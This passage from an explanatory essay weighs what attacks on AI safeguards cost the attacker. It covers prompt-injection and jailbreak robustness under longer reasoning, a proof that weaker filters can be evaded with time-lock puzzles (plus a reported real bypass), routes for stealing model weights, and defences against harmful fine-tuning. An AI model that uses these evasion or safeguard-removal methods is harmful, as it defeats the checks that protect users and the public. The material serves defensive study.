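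In one experiment, the attacker could insert text into an arithmetic question to try to make the model answer incorrectly, although the model had instructions to ignore that text. More effort by the attacker raised the success rate, but for any fixed amount of effort, the rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer. The researchers found a similar pattern when they hid instructions in web pages that the model had to read.

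Longer reasoning did little against requests for help with misuse, which matter more for dangerous capabilities. An automated attacker succeeded within a few attempts however long the model reasoned. Zaremba and colleagues attributed this to ambiguous rules. Some information has both harmful and harmless uses, and if a request shows no sign of bad intent, the model's policy may allow an answer. Longer reasoning can help a model apply clear rules more reliably, but the developer still has to decide what ambiguous rules should permit.

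Human testers did find o1-preview harder to attack when it reasoned for longer. Forty testers attacked the model at five reasoning settings without knowing which one they faced. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest setting and 22.6 at the highest, with little difference among the three middle settings. Prompts that had worked at other settings succeeded 36% of the time at the lowest setting and 19% at the highest.

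How much extra reasoning costs the attacker relative to the defender depends on who pays for it. Suppose the highest reasoning setting uses ten times as much computation per answer as the lowest. If the provider charges for computation, an honest user pays ten times as much and an attacker pays about 20 times as much, because the attacker also needs twice as many attempts. If users pay a flat monthly subscription, the provider covers the tenfold cost of every answer, and the attacker only spends twice as much time.

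*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) repeated some of this work on 12 open-weight reasoning models, with reasoning limits ranging from 100 to 16,000 tokens. With the longest reasoning, QwQ-32B ignored about 75% of the instructions planted in its input, up from 35% with the shortest. It also became better at keeping secrets that its operator had put in the prompt. Refusals of harmful requests hardly changed. Qwen3-8B, for example, refused about 70% at every length.

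These results count only the final answer. If the attacker can also read the reasoning, a longer chain gives the model more chances to write something harmful or secret. If each token has at least a probability *p* of revealing such material, the chance that it appears in *L* tokens is at least 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*L*</sup>. With *p* at one in 10,000, this minimum is about 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000. In the experiments, as the reasoning grew longer, the share of harmful requests for which it stayed safe fell by 20 to 40 percentage points. A provider can hide the reasoning of a hosted model, but anyone who runs an open-weight model can read all of it.

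Extra reasoning also works better in a model that is already hard to fool. In *Get Rich or Die Scaling*, McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) studied models that answer questions about pictures. They began with a weak result from the OpenAI study, in which attackers altered images to make a version of o1 misidentify them. At the highest level of reasoning shown, the attacks still succeeded 39% of the time, down from 46%.

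McDonald and colleagues thought a model must first understand an altered image well enough to follow instructions about it. They compared models with different amounts of adversarial training, first asking each for an immediate answer and then letting it reason step by step.

| Model | Adversarial training | Correct on altered images, immediate answer | Correct with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5 | None | 38.0% | 44.5% |
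| FARE-LLaVA-v1.5 | Light | 56.0% | 65.5% |
| Delta2-LLaVA-v1.5 | Extensive | 62.0% | 73.0% |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-90B | None reported | 27.0% | 27.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-VL-72B | None reported | 13.0% | 18.0% |

Only the two models with adversarial training showed a statistically significant improvement at the researchers' strict threshold. The last two models had a much longer list of possible answers, so their scores aren't comparable with the others, but those scores still suggest that size alone doesn't produce the benefit.

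The difference was larger against attackers who had the weights. In these tests, the researchers added computation by repeating a defensive sentence in the prompt. With strong alterations to the image, five repetitions raised the average number of attack steps needed from 25 to 63 for the model with extensive adversarial training, but only from 6.2 to 7.4 for the one with none. A few extra sentences take little compute, so this is one of the more efficient ways for a defender to increase an attacker's work, although a hundred steps is not many for a determined attacker. McDonald and colleagues warn that adversarial training can make a model worse at ordinary tasks.

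### Filters with less computation than the model

Many providers also put a filter in front of the model to block dangerous prompts. They can update the filter without retraining the model, but the filter has to be smaller and faster than the model (Quanta Magazine, *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes*, 2025). Ball, Gluch and colleagues proved in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) that a filter that uses less computation than the model can be impossible to secure.

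Their proof relies on *time-lock puzzles*, which Ronald Rivest and colleagues introduced in 1996 as a way to keep a message unreadable until a later time. The sender can make the puzzle quickly, but anyone else must do a chosen number of computing steps, *t*, to read the message. Each step needs the result of the one before, so extra processors don't help. In the original design, each step squares the previous result and keeps the remainder after division by the product of two large primes. The sender knows the primes and can use them to skip most of the work.

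The theorem concerns a filter that

- runs significantly faster than the model,
- can test the model beforehand but cannot see inside it, and
- must let nearly all innocent prompts through.

Ball and colleagues assume that time-lock puzzles exist and that innocent prompts vary a great deal. They prove that for any such source of innocent prompts, there is a model, and a source of harmful prompts for it, such that no filter of this kind can tell the harmful prompts from the innocent ones. Producing the harmful prompts takes about as much computation as producing innocent ones. Roughly, the attacker hides a request that the model has enough time to uncover but the filter does not.

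The theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, which is unproven. The original design works only if nobody without the primes can do the repeated squaring much faster than one step at a time. A large quantum computer could break that design, but cryptographers have since built others from problems they expect to be hard for quantum computers too. If all of these designs failed, the theorem's proof would no longer hold, but that would not make filters reliable.

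Here, a puzzle that takes computation to solve works against the defender. Hashcash makes the user solve a puzzle set by the provider, whereas a time-lock puzzle is set by the attacker and the filter would have to solve it. Raising *t* takes the attacker very little extra computation, but the filter would need more computation for each puzzle to keep up. The filter also can't do this work only for suspicious prompts, because the harmful ones look like all the others.

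Checking the model's answers instead of the prompts doesn't remove the problem. Ball and colleagues proved that, for any model, there is another with a similar running time whose harmful outputs no efficient filter can distinguish from the first model's outputs. This holds even if the filter uses more computation than the model. However, the result covers cases where judging whether an answer is harmful is very hard, such as a complex business plan with hidden consequences. It is much less relevant to plain instructions for making a weapon, which a competent reader could recognise.

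### Whether the theorem applies to real filters

The theorem shows that some models have prompts that no filter faster than the model can catch. It doesn't show that any commercial model is one of them, or how often a deployed filter fails. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the model in their proof may behave in a contrived way. Quanta Magazine goes further than the theorem in reporting that every safety system that uses less computation than its model will always have vulnerabilities.

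The researchers reply that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have often turned into real attacks. One example they give is a flaw in programs on the Ethereum blockchain that people regarded as a theoretical curiosity until thieves used it to steal over $60 million in 2016. A practical attack on AI filters followed their paper within months. Jaiden Fairoze and colleagues exploited the difference in power between filter and model to get forbidden answers from Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok, according to Quanta Magazine. Fairoze said the theorem had inspired the attack, although the attack used no real cryptography.

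That attack shows the gap was exploitable in those products, but a provider can close a particular gap once it knows about it. A filter can also take a lot of effort to defeat even if no proof guarantees that it will, as the long search for a universal jailbreak in Fable 5 suggests. NIST drew a similar lesson from a different proof, which showed that no fixed set of guardrails can withstand every adaptive attack. It advised organisations to keep monitoring their systems and updating the guardrails.

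A provider could avoid the conditions of the prompt theorem by using a filter as powerful as the model. If the filter needed as much computation per query as the model, it would double the computation for every answer, whereas a filter that needed a twentieth as much would add 5%. Ball and colleagues also object that the provider would have to make sure the filter itself was safe. If the provider could do that, it might as well use the filter to answer the questions and discard the model.

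This objection is strongest when the provider doesn't trust the model at all. A provider that builds both the model and the filter could use a second copy of the model as the filter and have it only judge requests. It could also build a monitor that reads the model's internal calculations as the model runs, which would reuse computation already done. The prompt theorem doesn't rule out such a monitor, because it covers only filters that have no access to the model's internals.

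The provider could also limit the added computation by running the powerful filter on a random sample of queries after the model has answered them. Checking 5% would add about 5% to the provider's computation. If the filter recognised every harmful query it checked, an attacker who made 50 of them would have a 92% chance of being caught at least once, but one who needed only a single answer would have a 5% chance.

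## Stolen weights and costs that are paid only once

A provider's filter can't protect a model once its weights are stolen, because the thief can run the model without the filter. The most literal way to apply password protection here would be to encrypt the weight file with a key derived from a password, using a memory-hard function such as Argon2. A thief with the encrypted file would then have to do a heavy computation for every password they tried.

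### Why slow hashing adds almost nothing

A developer can encrypt the weights with a random key, which needs no stretching, and keep the key in a key management system, a service that controls which people and programs may use it. RAND included such a system in all but the most basic of the five levels of security it described in 2024.

Encryption also does little to protect a model in use. A chip needs the actual weights to compute an answer, so the server must decrypt them first. Commercial models run day and night, so their servers always need the key or the decrypted weights. Instead of guessing the key, a thief can look for a software flaw that gives control of a server, an employee with access to the weights, or a copy that someone forgot to encrypt.

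Even if the company used a password, the computation would not favour the defender. If a server spends one second deriving the key when it starts, a thief who has stolen the password also spends one second, so the first of the five conditions, repetition, is not met.

The password manager LastPass had the highest known repetition count in Blocki and colleagues' study, but it was later breached by attackers who, according to RAND, started with a flaw in media software on an employee's personal computer. A fix for the flaw had been available for more than two years.

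### Theft as a class break

Class breaks are almost free to repeat. Stealing weights is an extreme case because one successful theft produces a file that anyone can copy. If the theft costs $10 million and a million people download the weights, that is $10 per person, and none of them needs the thief's skill.

Changing a password makes a leaked hash of it useless, but the owner of stolen model weights has no similar remedy. Training a new model doesn't affect the stolen copies, and the owner can't withdraw them, increase the compute needed to run them or repair their safeguards. According to RAND, which cited press reports about models from Meta and the French company Mistral, at least one leading model, and perhaps a second, had permanently leaked by 2024.

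Because the thief pays only once, the theft has to cost more than everything they expect to gain from the weights. Thieves who could train a similar model themselves would not pay more than the cost of training to steal one. In the early 2025 essay *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, the AI policy researcher Brundage sets the goal of making theft cost much more than recreating the model. GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million to train, so theft at that price would exceed the budget of RAND's fourth class of attacker. The fifth class could afford it but would do better to train its own model.

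This ceiling rises with the cost of training. Brundage expected training runs to soon cost more than the reported sum of around a billion dollars spent on Stuxnet, the sabotage of Iran's nuclear programme. The comparison also doesn't cover a terrorist group that could not train a leading model at any price and might spend all it has.

The flaws that thieves exploit can be class breaks too, because a flaw in widely used software works against many targets. But each use risks exposing the flaw. In *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, a February 2024 talk, Jeffrey Ladish of the nonprofit Palisade Research explained that defenders may notice an attack, analyse it and fix the flaw. The attacker then has to spend millions of dollars developing a new exploit. This is one of the few costs that a state might have to pay again for each theft, but only if defenders notice the attack.

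### RAND's security levels and theft routes

RAND defined each of its five security levels by which of the five classes of attacker it should stop. It drew up the measures with help from more than 30 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government. Each level includes everything in the levels below it.

| Level | Whom it should usually stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
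| 1 | Amateurs | Encryption where practical, access controls, a second proof of identity at login |
| 2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Weights stored only on servers, keys in a key management system, security tests by outsiders |
| 3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Software that lets staff use the weights but makes copying them harder, approval by more than one person, two independent layers of security |
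| 4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | Isolated storage, limits on outgoing data built into hardware, four independent layers |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage on a completely isolated network, no back-up way to retrieve keys, eight independent layers |

RAND offered these as benchmarks to adapt, not as a certification standard. In 2024, it judged that level 5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies.

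Adding layers of security can lower an attacker's chances of success much faster than it raises their costs. Suppose each layer costs $1 million to break. Eight layers then cost $8 million, which is still within the budget of RAND's fourth class of attacker. If an attacker instead has a one-in-ten chance of getting through each layer before someone stops them, their chance of getting through two is 1%, and their chance of getting through eight is one in 100 million. The chances multiply like this only if the layers are independent, and a single employee with broad access may be able to pass several at once.

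RAND also listed 38 ways to steal the weights, in nine categories. Four cover familiar kinds of hacking: running unauthorised code, misusing someone's credentials, defeating the access-control system, and bypassing it, for example by finding a less protected copy. A fifth covers attacks specific to AI, including distillation. Of the remaining four, one covers both eavesdropping and reaching isolated networks, and the others cover physical entry, attacks through suppliers, and attacks through people, by bribery, extortion or planting job candidates.

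Password guessing is one of the 38 routes. The experts thought that eight of the routes were probably out of reach for the three weaker classes of attacker but open to at least one of the two strongest. RAND warned that extra spending on one category does not make up for a gap in another. A company that makes one route very expensive for attackers may therefore only send them to another. The condition that attackers have no other route is already hard to meet for passwords, and it is much harder to meet for model weights.

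### How well developers protect weights now

Anthropic strengthened its security when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes more than 100 new controls. An employee who needs access to the weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the access expires automatically. Anthropic intended the controls to stop criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies and untargeted attacks by state-sponsored groups.

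Anthropic's "level 3" left out states that target the company specifically and "sophisticated insiders". That term covers anyone who has, or can request, access to the systems that process the weights, including the employees best placed to steal them. The Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2023, revised repeatedly) had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state until Anthropic widened the exclusion on 14 May 2025. Its "level 3" therefore differs from RAND's, which includes insiders.

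The policy changed again in February 2026. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic now argues that some of its earlier commitments make sense only if other companies match them, because it might otherwise fall behind. The blogger thezvi notes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the new version names RAND's level 4 in its recommendations for the industry.

In August 2026, Anthropic wrote in a risk report that no leading developer, itself included, was secure against sophisticated insiders and states using previously unknown flaws (Faisal, 2026). The same article, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, summarises a Financial Times report of 4 December in which two people familiar with security reviews said that OpenAI and Anthropic were both at or just below RAND's level 3. Anthropic objected that RAND had made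 the assessments without access to its internal systems, and Reuters could not verify the report.

OpenAI has published less on this question. In an older statement, reported in VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*, it said that outsiders use its most capable models through an interface, which keeps the weights under its control. This is true of any hosted model and doesn't show how well the company could resist a break-in.

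### The dispute over state attackers

The experts RAND interviewed disagreed most about the strongest attackers. Some thought level 3 would be enough to stop everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. They also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted on a number in the low tens, and others thought such a sharp reduction was unnecessary or unworkable.

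Ladish, who worked on Anthropic's security team until 2022, guessed in the 2024 talk that most AI companies were between levels 2 and 3. Ladish thought the most advanced states could break into almost any target, but that this took enough resources that they chose targets carefully, and that they would very probably choose the leading AI companies. Ladish guessed that reaching level 5 might take about a third of an AI company's budget. If only one company spent this much, it would fall behind its competitors.

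Brundage is more hopeful, partly because the goal is narrower. People can carry a research idea out in their heads, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues similarly note that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can give one away. Weights are far too large to leak in these ways, and hardly anyone needs to handle them directly, since even researchers can usually work with a model through an interface. Brundage compares weights to the secret keys behind the certificates that browsers use to recognise genuine websites. Those keys would be worth billions of dollars to a thief, yet their owners routinely keep them safe while billions of people rely on them.

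The comparison with certificate keys is encouraging but imperfect. A key is tiny, does one simple job and can stay inside a specialised device, while a popular model has to run on many chips at once and researchers keep changing it.

Brundage and Ladish agree more than the titles of their papers suggest. Both think the problem can be solved without new science and want governments to share the cost. Brundage also accepts that no company could adopt a measure that halved the speed of its research when its rivals were only months behind.

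In May 2026, Anthropic was sceptical that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years, when it thought powerful AI might arrive. By October, it had built prototype isolated environments and was running work in them to measure how much productivity it would lose, though these tests mostly set physical security aside. It planned to run some models for use in isolated environments "in the near future", but still said it could not promise any specific level of effectiveness against future attackers.

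### Slowing the copy

Theft does take longer for a larger model, because the thief has to move a larger file. If the weights take up *S* bytes and the network lets out *r* bytes per second, copying them takes *S*/*r* seconds. One terabyte (a trillion bytes) takes about 17 minutes at a gigabyte per second and about 11.6 days at a megabyte per second. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, would take about 23 days at the slower speed.

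Limiting how fast data can leave the defender's network is the nearest equivalent of key stretching for weights. An honest user never needs the whole weights file. A 750-word answer is about 4,500 bytes of text, so a thief must move more than 200 million times as much data as a user who asks one question. Renting more computers speeds up password cracking but not this transfer, because the limit is on the defender's network.

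In May 2025, Anthropic introduced what it called preliminary limits on the flow of data out of the secure computing environments where the weights are. It described this control as more experimental than most of its other new ones, which it called established practice. It hoped to lower the limits over time until stealing the weights before anyone noticed would be very difficult, even for an attacker who had broken deep into its systems. To set the limits, the company also had to find out what data was leaving its systems and why, which helped it detect attacks.

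Slowing a transfer protects the weights only if defenders use the extra time to catch the thief. Suppose they have a 20% chance each day of noticing a transfer in progress. At ten megabytes per second, copying a terabyte takes a little over a day, and the thief has a 77% chance of finishing unnoticed. At one megabyte per second, copying takes ten times as long and that chance falls to about 8%. Against a rich attacker, a tenfold delay therefore protects the weights far more than a tenfold increase in price. The calculation assumes that a slow transfer is as noticeable each day as a fast one, which may not be true.

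An extra week or two would matter little without good detection, because most advanced attackers, as RAND noted, stay inside a system for years before anyone discovers them. Anthropic planned in 2024 to plant fake model weights as bait, since no honest employee would have reason to touch them. An alarm from a fake file would be useful in the first hours of an attack, when a limit on outgoing data leaves time to respond.

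The experts RAND consulted argued heatedly about such limits. Some considered them extremely useful and only a minor inconvenience, while others thought them ineffective and very damaging to legitimate use. Who is right probably depends partly on what the model produces. One megabyte per second is enough for about 19 million 750-word answers per day, which might suit one data centre serving text, but it would be far too little for a service that produces video or for researchers who regularly move large files between sites.

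A network limit also doesn't stop someone from carrying a storage device out of the building. For level 5, RAND therefore called for rules that would stop even approved staff from taking large amounts of data out of the room. The advantage shrinks if developers learn to fit dangerous capabilities into smaller models, since a file one-hundredth the size takes one-hundredth of the time to send out.

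### The hardware to run a stolen model

The thief still needs hardware to run the stolen model. RAND's estimate of less than half a cent per thousand tokens may be too low for a lone thief, because a commercial provider spreads the cost of its hardware across many users. A lone thief needs enough memory to hold the whole model even to ask it one question.

Suppose the weights take up two terabytes and the thief rents processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each, at $3 an hour. Holding the weights in memory takes at least 25 processors, which cost $75 an hour. RAND's first class of attacker, with $1,000, could pay for about 13 hours. The second class could pay for five to six days, and the third, with $1 million, for about a year and a half.

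The cost of hardware is therefore some obstacle to an amateur working alone, but hardly any to a criminal group. Even the amateur may not have to pay it, because whoever runs the model can sell access, as an ordinary provider does, and spread the cost among the buyers. A cloud company could refuse to rent hardware to a suspicious customer, but it would first have to notice what the customer was running.

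Hardware limits how widely a state can use a stolen model. Thousands of copies doing research around the clock would need a large data centre, and a country short of advanced chips would have to take them from other work. Brundage similarly calls computing hardware relatively easy to govern. Chip controls may therefore limit the economic or military benefit of a theft, but they would not stop a state, or anyone else with a few dozen processors, from getting a small number of dangerous answers.

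### Tying weights to a key or a chip

If ordinary encryption fails because a server has to decrypt the weights, one remedy is to let only the chip decrypt them. This is the purpose of confidential computing, which works roughly as follows:

1. The developer encrypts the weights and keeps the key on a separate server.
2. When a machine starts, its chip sends a signed statement that identifies the chip and the software it is running.
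3. The key server checks the statement and releases the key only to an approved chip running approved software.
4. The chip decrypts the weights inside a protected area that the machine's other software and its administrators can't read.

Someone who copied the file, or took over the rest of the machine, would get only encrypted data. The experts RAND consulted overwhelmingly agreed that this was an important next step, but in mid-2024 RAND considered the technology too immature for production. In early 2025, Brundage wrote that the available versions could not yet handle weights as large as those companies actually use, and that nobody had tested them enough to be confident they would withstand serious attackers.

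Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) lists among its candidate projects, as of February, a study of whether confidential computing could cover a model's whole development. By April, Anthropic had instead started two others. One was the prototype isolated environment. The other produced a prototype, running on Anthropic's live service, that checks whether an answer came from a particular set of weights. This check could reveal that someone had tampered with or replaced a model, but it would not stop a thief from running a copy elsewhere.

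Confidential computing would block several of the routes to stealing weights that RAND lists and make others harder, but it would not add work to each use of stolen weights. One listed route is defeating the physical protections of hardware, and an attacker who extracted the weights from one approved chip could copy them like any other file. Giving every chip its own key would not help, because each key unlocks the same weights.

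Other researchers have tried to build the key into the model's calculations. The developer trains the model with secret changes to some of its intermediate results, and an approved chip holding the key makes the same changes when it runs the model. A thief can read every weight but gets poor answers from the model without the key. Researchers have tested this mainly on small image classifiers, many thousands of times smaller than a trillion-parameter language model, so good results are weak evidence that it would work on a large one. Further training might also repair the model without the key, and one person could do that and share the result.

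A third possibility is to build the protection into chips instead of the weights. Chips would load a model only if it had a certificate from an approved authority, much as a browser checks a website's certificate. In principle, this could block both stolen weights and dangerously altered open-weight models. Nearly every maker of suitable chips would have to cooperate, and chips already in use would need an update that their owners could decline. The authority would also have to decide which of the many harmless models modified by companies and hobbyists should get certificates. The idea is still only a proposal. It would least hinder states that can make their own chips or stockpile old ones.

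## Making open weights expensive to fine-tune

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up control over the networks they travel on and the chips that run them. It can still change the weights before release so that the model works normally but takes a lot of effort to retrain for harm. Researchers use the term "tamper resistance" for how much effort someone who holds the weights needs to restore a capability that a safeguard removed or blocked. Ideally, only someone trying to misuse the model would face the extra effort.

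### The immunization conditions

Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024) set out what such a defence would have to achieve in *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks*. They assume the attacker has the weights, enough harmful training data and a limited budget, measured in training steps. In each step, the attacker shows the model a small batch of examples, measures how far its answers are from the desired ones, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. The researchers exclude attackers who have the resources to train a similar model from scratch, because these attackers don't need the developer's weights and so can't be hindered by changes to them.

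They call a model immunized if it meets these conditions:

- *Resistance*: training on harmful data does not make the model harmful within the attacker's budget.
- *Stability*: the model performs about as well on harmless tasks as it did before the defence.
- *Generalization*: the defence works against harmful data that the defender has never seen.
- *Trainability*: people can still fine-tune the model for harmless purposes in about as many steps as before.

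Let *h*(*t*) be the model's harmfulness after *t* steps of an attack, as measured by some test, and let φ be the highest level the defender will accept. Resistance is strong if *h*(*t*) ≤ φ for every *t*, and weak if this holds for every *t* within the attacker's budget. Weak resistance is a work factor in Saltzer and Schroeder's sense.

Defences need to generalize because defenders don't know what data attackers will use. A defence built with some examples of toxic text should at least work against fine-tuning on other toxic text. It is harder to build one that also works against a different kind of harmful data, such as answers to questions about committing crimes.

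The 2024 paper treats trainability as optional because a model that nobody can fine-tune is still protected. But it warns that without trainability, people with harmless purposes would also want to remove the defence. This is a serious weakness for an open-weight model, because removing the defence is a class break and only one of these people needs to do it.

### Why steps are not dollars

Training steps are a convenient unit because researchers can count them without knowing what an attacker pays for hardware. However, the computation a step requires depends on the size of the model and the number and length of the examples in each batch. With the same batch, a step takes roughly ten times as much computation on a model with 70 billion parameters as on one with 7 billion. A step with well-chosen data can also change a model much more than a step with poor data.

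Even thousands of fine-tuning steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026). In one of the longest published attacks, described in *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained a 6.9-billion-parameter model for 10,000 steps, which took about 17 hours on two processors. At $3 per processor-hour, that would cost about $100, a tenth of the budget of RAND's weakest class of attacker.

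O'Brien and colleagues themselves doubt that 10,000 steps is much of an obstacle. They reason that anyone able to run 100 steps almost certainly has the equipment and skill to run thousands more at little extra cost. They think good training data may be harder to get. They cite WMDP, a set of test questions and documents about subjects related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons. It cost more than $200,000 to make, even though its makers chose fairly harmless material. A dataset of dangerous information might require rarer expertise.

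Counting fine-tuning steps leaves out the cost of data, which may be the attacker's main expense. But only one attacker has to assemble a good dataset, because they can share it with the others.

### Training against simulated attacks

Most models refuse harmful requests because of training near the end of their development. The knowledge they are refusing to share is still in the weights, which helps explain why a few steps of further training can bring it back. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, tried to make this later training fail. Their method, TAR (short for Tampering Attack Resistance), starts from a model with an ordinary safeguard and repeats the following steps:

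1. Run a short simulated fine-tuning attack on the current model.
2. Measure how much of the dangerous knowledge or behaviour the attacked version has recovered.
3. Adjust the weights from before the attack in a direction that should make the attacked version safer.
4. As part of the same adjustment, keep the model's handling of harmless text close to what it was.

In symbols, TAR looks for weights θ that make the following sum as small as possible:

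λ<sub>1</sub> × average of *L*<sub>TR</sub>(attack(θ)) + λ<sub>2</sub> × *L*<sub>retain</sub>(θ).

The average is over the simulated attacks. *L*<sub>TR</sub> is high when an attack has worked, *L*<sub>retain</sub> is high when the model has lost ability on harmless text, and the two λs set the relative weight of these terms. Calculating exactly how a change in θ would affect every step of an attack would take too much computation, so TAR approximates the attack as a fixed change added to the weights.

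The choice of *L*<sub>TR</sub> made a large difference. For dangerous knowledge, making the attacked model as uncertain as possible about the next word worked better than making the attacker's training error as large as possible. When the researchers maximized the error, the model learned to make it rise sharply during the first few steps of the attack, but the attacker soon recovered. With the uncertainty objective, the simulated attacker eventually made no progress at any point in the attack.

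Tamirisa and colleagues tested TAR against up to 28 attacks, some as long as 5,000 steps. They added some of these attacks during development, after finding that the attacks broke earlier versions of TAR. In the abstract of their first paper, they claimed that adversaries could not remove the safeguards "even after thousands of steps of fine-tuning". Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2025) claimed only "hundreds of steps" in the conference version, published the next year.

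Outside tests suggest that the lower figure is closer to the truth. According to Casper and colleagues, papers that propose defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training examples, but when other researchers attack the same kinds of defence, the best last only several hundred steps. The defences that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. O'Brien and colleagues left TAR out of their experiments partly for this reason, and partly because it was expensive to run and hard to get working.

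### Leaving dangerous text out of the training data

Instead of hiding dangerous knowledge, a developer can try to keep the model from learning it. O'Brien and colleagues did this by filtering the text on which they trained their models:

1. A language model picked out technical terms from 15,231 scientific papers related to biological threats. After a second check, this produced a blocklist of 6,178 terms.
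2. Simple software searched every training document for these terms. About 92% of documents did not contain enough of them to raise concern and went straight into the training set.
3. A small classifier read the remaining documents and removed those it judged likely to contain the unwanted knowledge.

The researchers also made a stronger filter that skipped the classifier and removed everything the blocklist flagged. It threw out a lot of harmless biology but missed very little, since the blocklist caught 98% of the relevant documents in a test.

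The full filtering pipeline used only 0.83% as much computation as training the model, because a word search takes almost no computation and the classifier had to read only about 8% of the documents. But filtering took more than ten times as much computation as the 10,000-step attack, which processed 305 million tokens, about 0.06% of the 550 billion used to train the model.

Filtering reduced the models' knowledge of the targeted material. On 868 multiple-choice biology questions chosen because they are hard to guess, the unfiltered model scored 43.2% and the strongly filtered one 34.7%, compared with 25% for random guessing. The researchers saw no loss of ability on unrelated subjects.

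They then fine-tuned the filtered models on scientific papers about the missing subjects. The models substantially resisted this fine-tuning for up to 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as models with the best defences added after training. Harmless fine-tuning on encyclopedia articles didn't increase the filtered models' knowledge of biological threats, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, another defence that scrambles a model's internal processing of dangerous subjects.

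A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it. When O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer in the prompt, the filtered models did well. Adding circuit breaking largely prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passage. The researchers note that the model may add little in such cases, because a person who can find the passage could also read it.

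Filtering also seems to work only for some kinds of harm. It can remove facts that appear in a small share of documents, but a model doesn't need specialised facts to be abusive or to go along with a criminal's request. Casper and colleagues add that nobody yet knows whether filtering can separate offensive hacking from defensive security work, which draws on much of the same knowledge. They also cite a study that found filtering ineffective in OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss, which suggests the details of the filter matter.

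### Making ordinary training unstable

*Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) takes a more mathematical approach. Its method, SpecDef (short for Spectral Deformation), interferes with training without changing the model's knowledge or answers.

Training a model is like walking downhill in fog, where the walker's position represents the model's weights and the height of the ground represents its error. At each step, the trainer finds the direction in which the error falls fastest and moves the weights that way. The size of the move is the steepness of the slope multiplied by the *learning rate*, a number the trainer chooses. *Curvature* describes how quickly the slope changes. In a narrow valley with steep sides, a long step can land higher up on the opposite side, where the ground is steeper, so the next step is longer and overshoots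 even further.

Suppose a model has a single weight *x* and its error is ½*Lx*<sup>2</sup>, where *L* is the curvature. The slope is *Lx*, so one step with learning rate η changes *x* to (1 − η*L*)*x*. If *L* is 1 and η is 0.5, each step halves the distance to the best value, which is zero. If *L* is 1,000, the same learning rate multiplies the distance by 499 at every step, so the error grows and training diverges. To avoid this, the trainer must keep η below 2/*L*, so higher curvature requires a lower learning rate.

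Smaller steps mean more of them. For an error surface shaped like a bowl, the fastest general method that relies only on slopes is sure to get within ε of the lowest error once the number of steps *k* satisfies

*k* ≥ √(2*L*‖θ<sub>0</sub> − θ<sub>\*</sub>‖<sup>2</sup> / ε) − 1.

Here θ<sub>0</sub> is the starting weights, θ<sub>\*</sub> is the best weights, and ‖θ<sub>0</sub> − θ<sub>\*</sub>‖ is the distance between them. If the expression under the root is 10,000, 99 steps are enough. If *L* becomes a million times larger, the formula gives 99,999 steps. For plain gradient descent on less regular surfaces, the corresponding formula grows with *L*<sup>2</sup>.

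These formulas give a number of steps that is always enough for an attack. They don't show that every attack needs that many, so evidence of the defence's strength has to come from experiments as well as from the mathematics.

A defender could also try to increase the distance to the harmful weights, or to place the model where training gets stuck at a high error. Rosati and colleagues chose to increase *L* instead because they consider both options unpromising. Fine-tuning usually starts close to its goal, and places where training gets permanently stuck are rare and very hard to find.

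To do this, they used a property of the weight matrices, the tables of numbers that make up each layer of a model. A matrix stretches its input by different factors in different directions, and mathematicians call these factors its singular values. The researchers proved that the curvature is at least as large as the biggest singular value of a suitable weight matrix, multiplied by a factor that depends on the rest of the network. SpecDef uses this as follows:

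1. Choose a few layers. The main experiments used five, picked at random.
2. Multiply the largest singular values in each of these layers by a large number α.
3. Next to each altered layer, insert a new one that shrinks the result back to its original size.

Suppose a tiny model multiplies its input by 2 and then by 1. With α set to 1,000, it multiplies by 2,000 and then by 0.001, which still doubles the input. Now suppose a training step adds 0.01 to the second number. The original model's output changes from 2 to 2.02 times the input, while the altered model's output jumps from 2 to 22 times the input.

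An attacker can lower the learning rate to avoid such jumps, but if α is large enough, the rate has to be so low that training has practically no effect. Applying the defence to ten layers of a 20-billion-parameter model takes less than 15 seconds. Even with α set to one billion, an 8-billion-parameter model's scores on standard tests changed by no more than about one percentage point.

The developer has to choose α carefully. If α is too low, it may speed up harmful training, because it makes each step more powerful without making training collapse. On the 20-billion-parameter model, an α of 1,000 did not reliably prevent harmful training, while 10,000 did.

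### A comparison of the three defences

Rosati and colleagues compared SpecDef with ten earlier defences by trying to restore the biology knowledge tested by the WMDP benchmark. They trained each model on some of the benchmark's questions and tested it on others. An attack succeeded if the model answered more than 60% of the test questions correctly within 510 steps. It failed if the model lost its general language ability first, since such a model would be useless to an attacker.

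| Model | Score before the attack | Steps to pass 60%, at a third of the highest learning rate | Steps to pass 60%, at the highest learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 48.2% | 20 | 10 |
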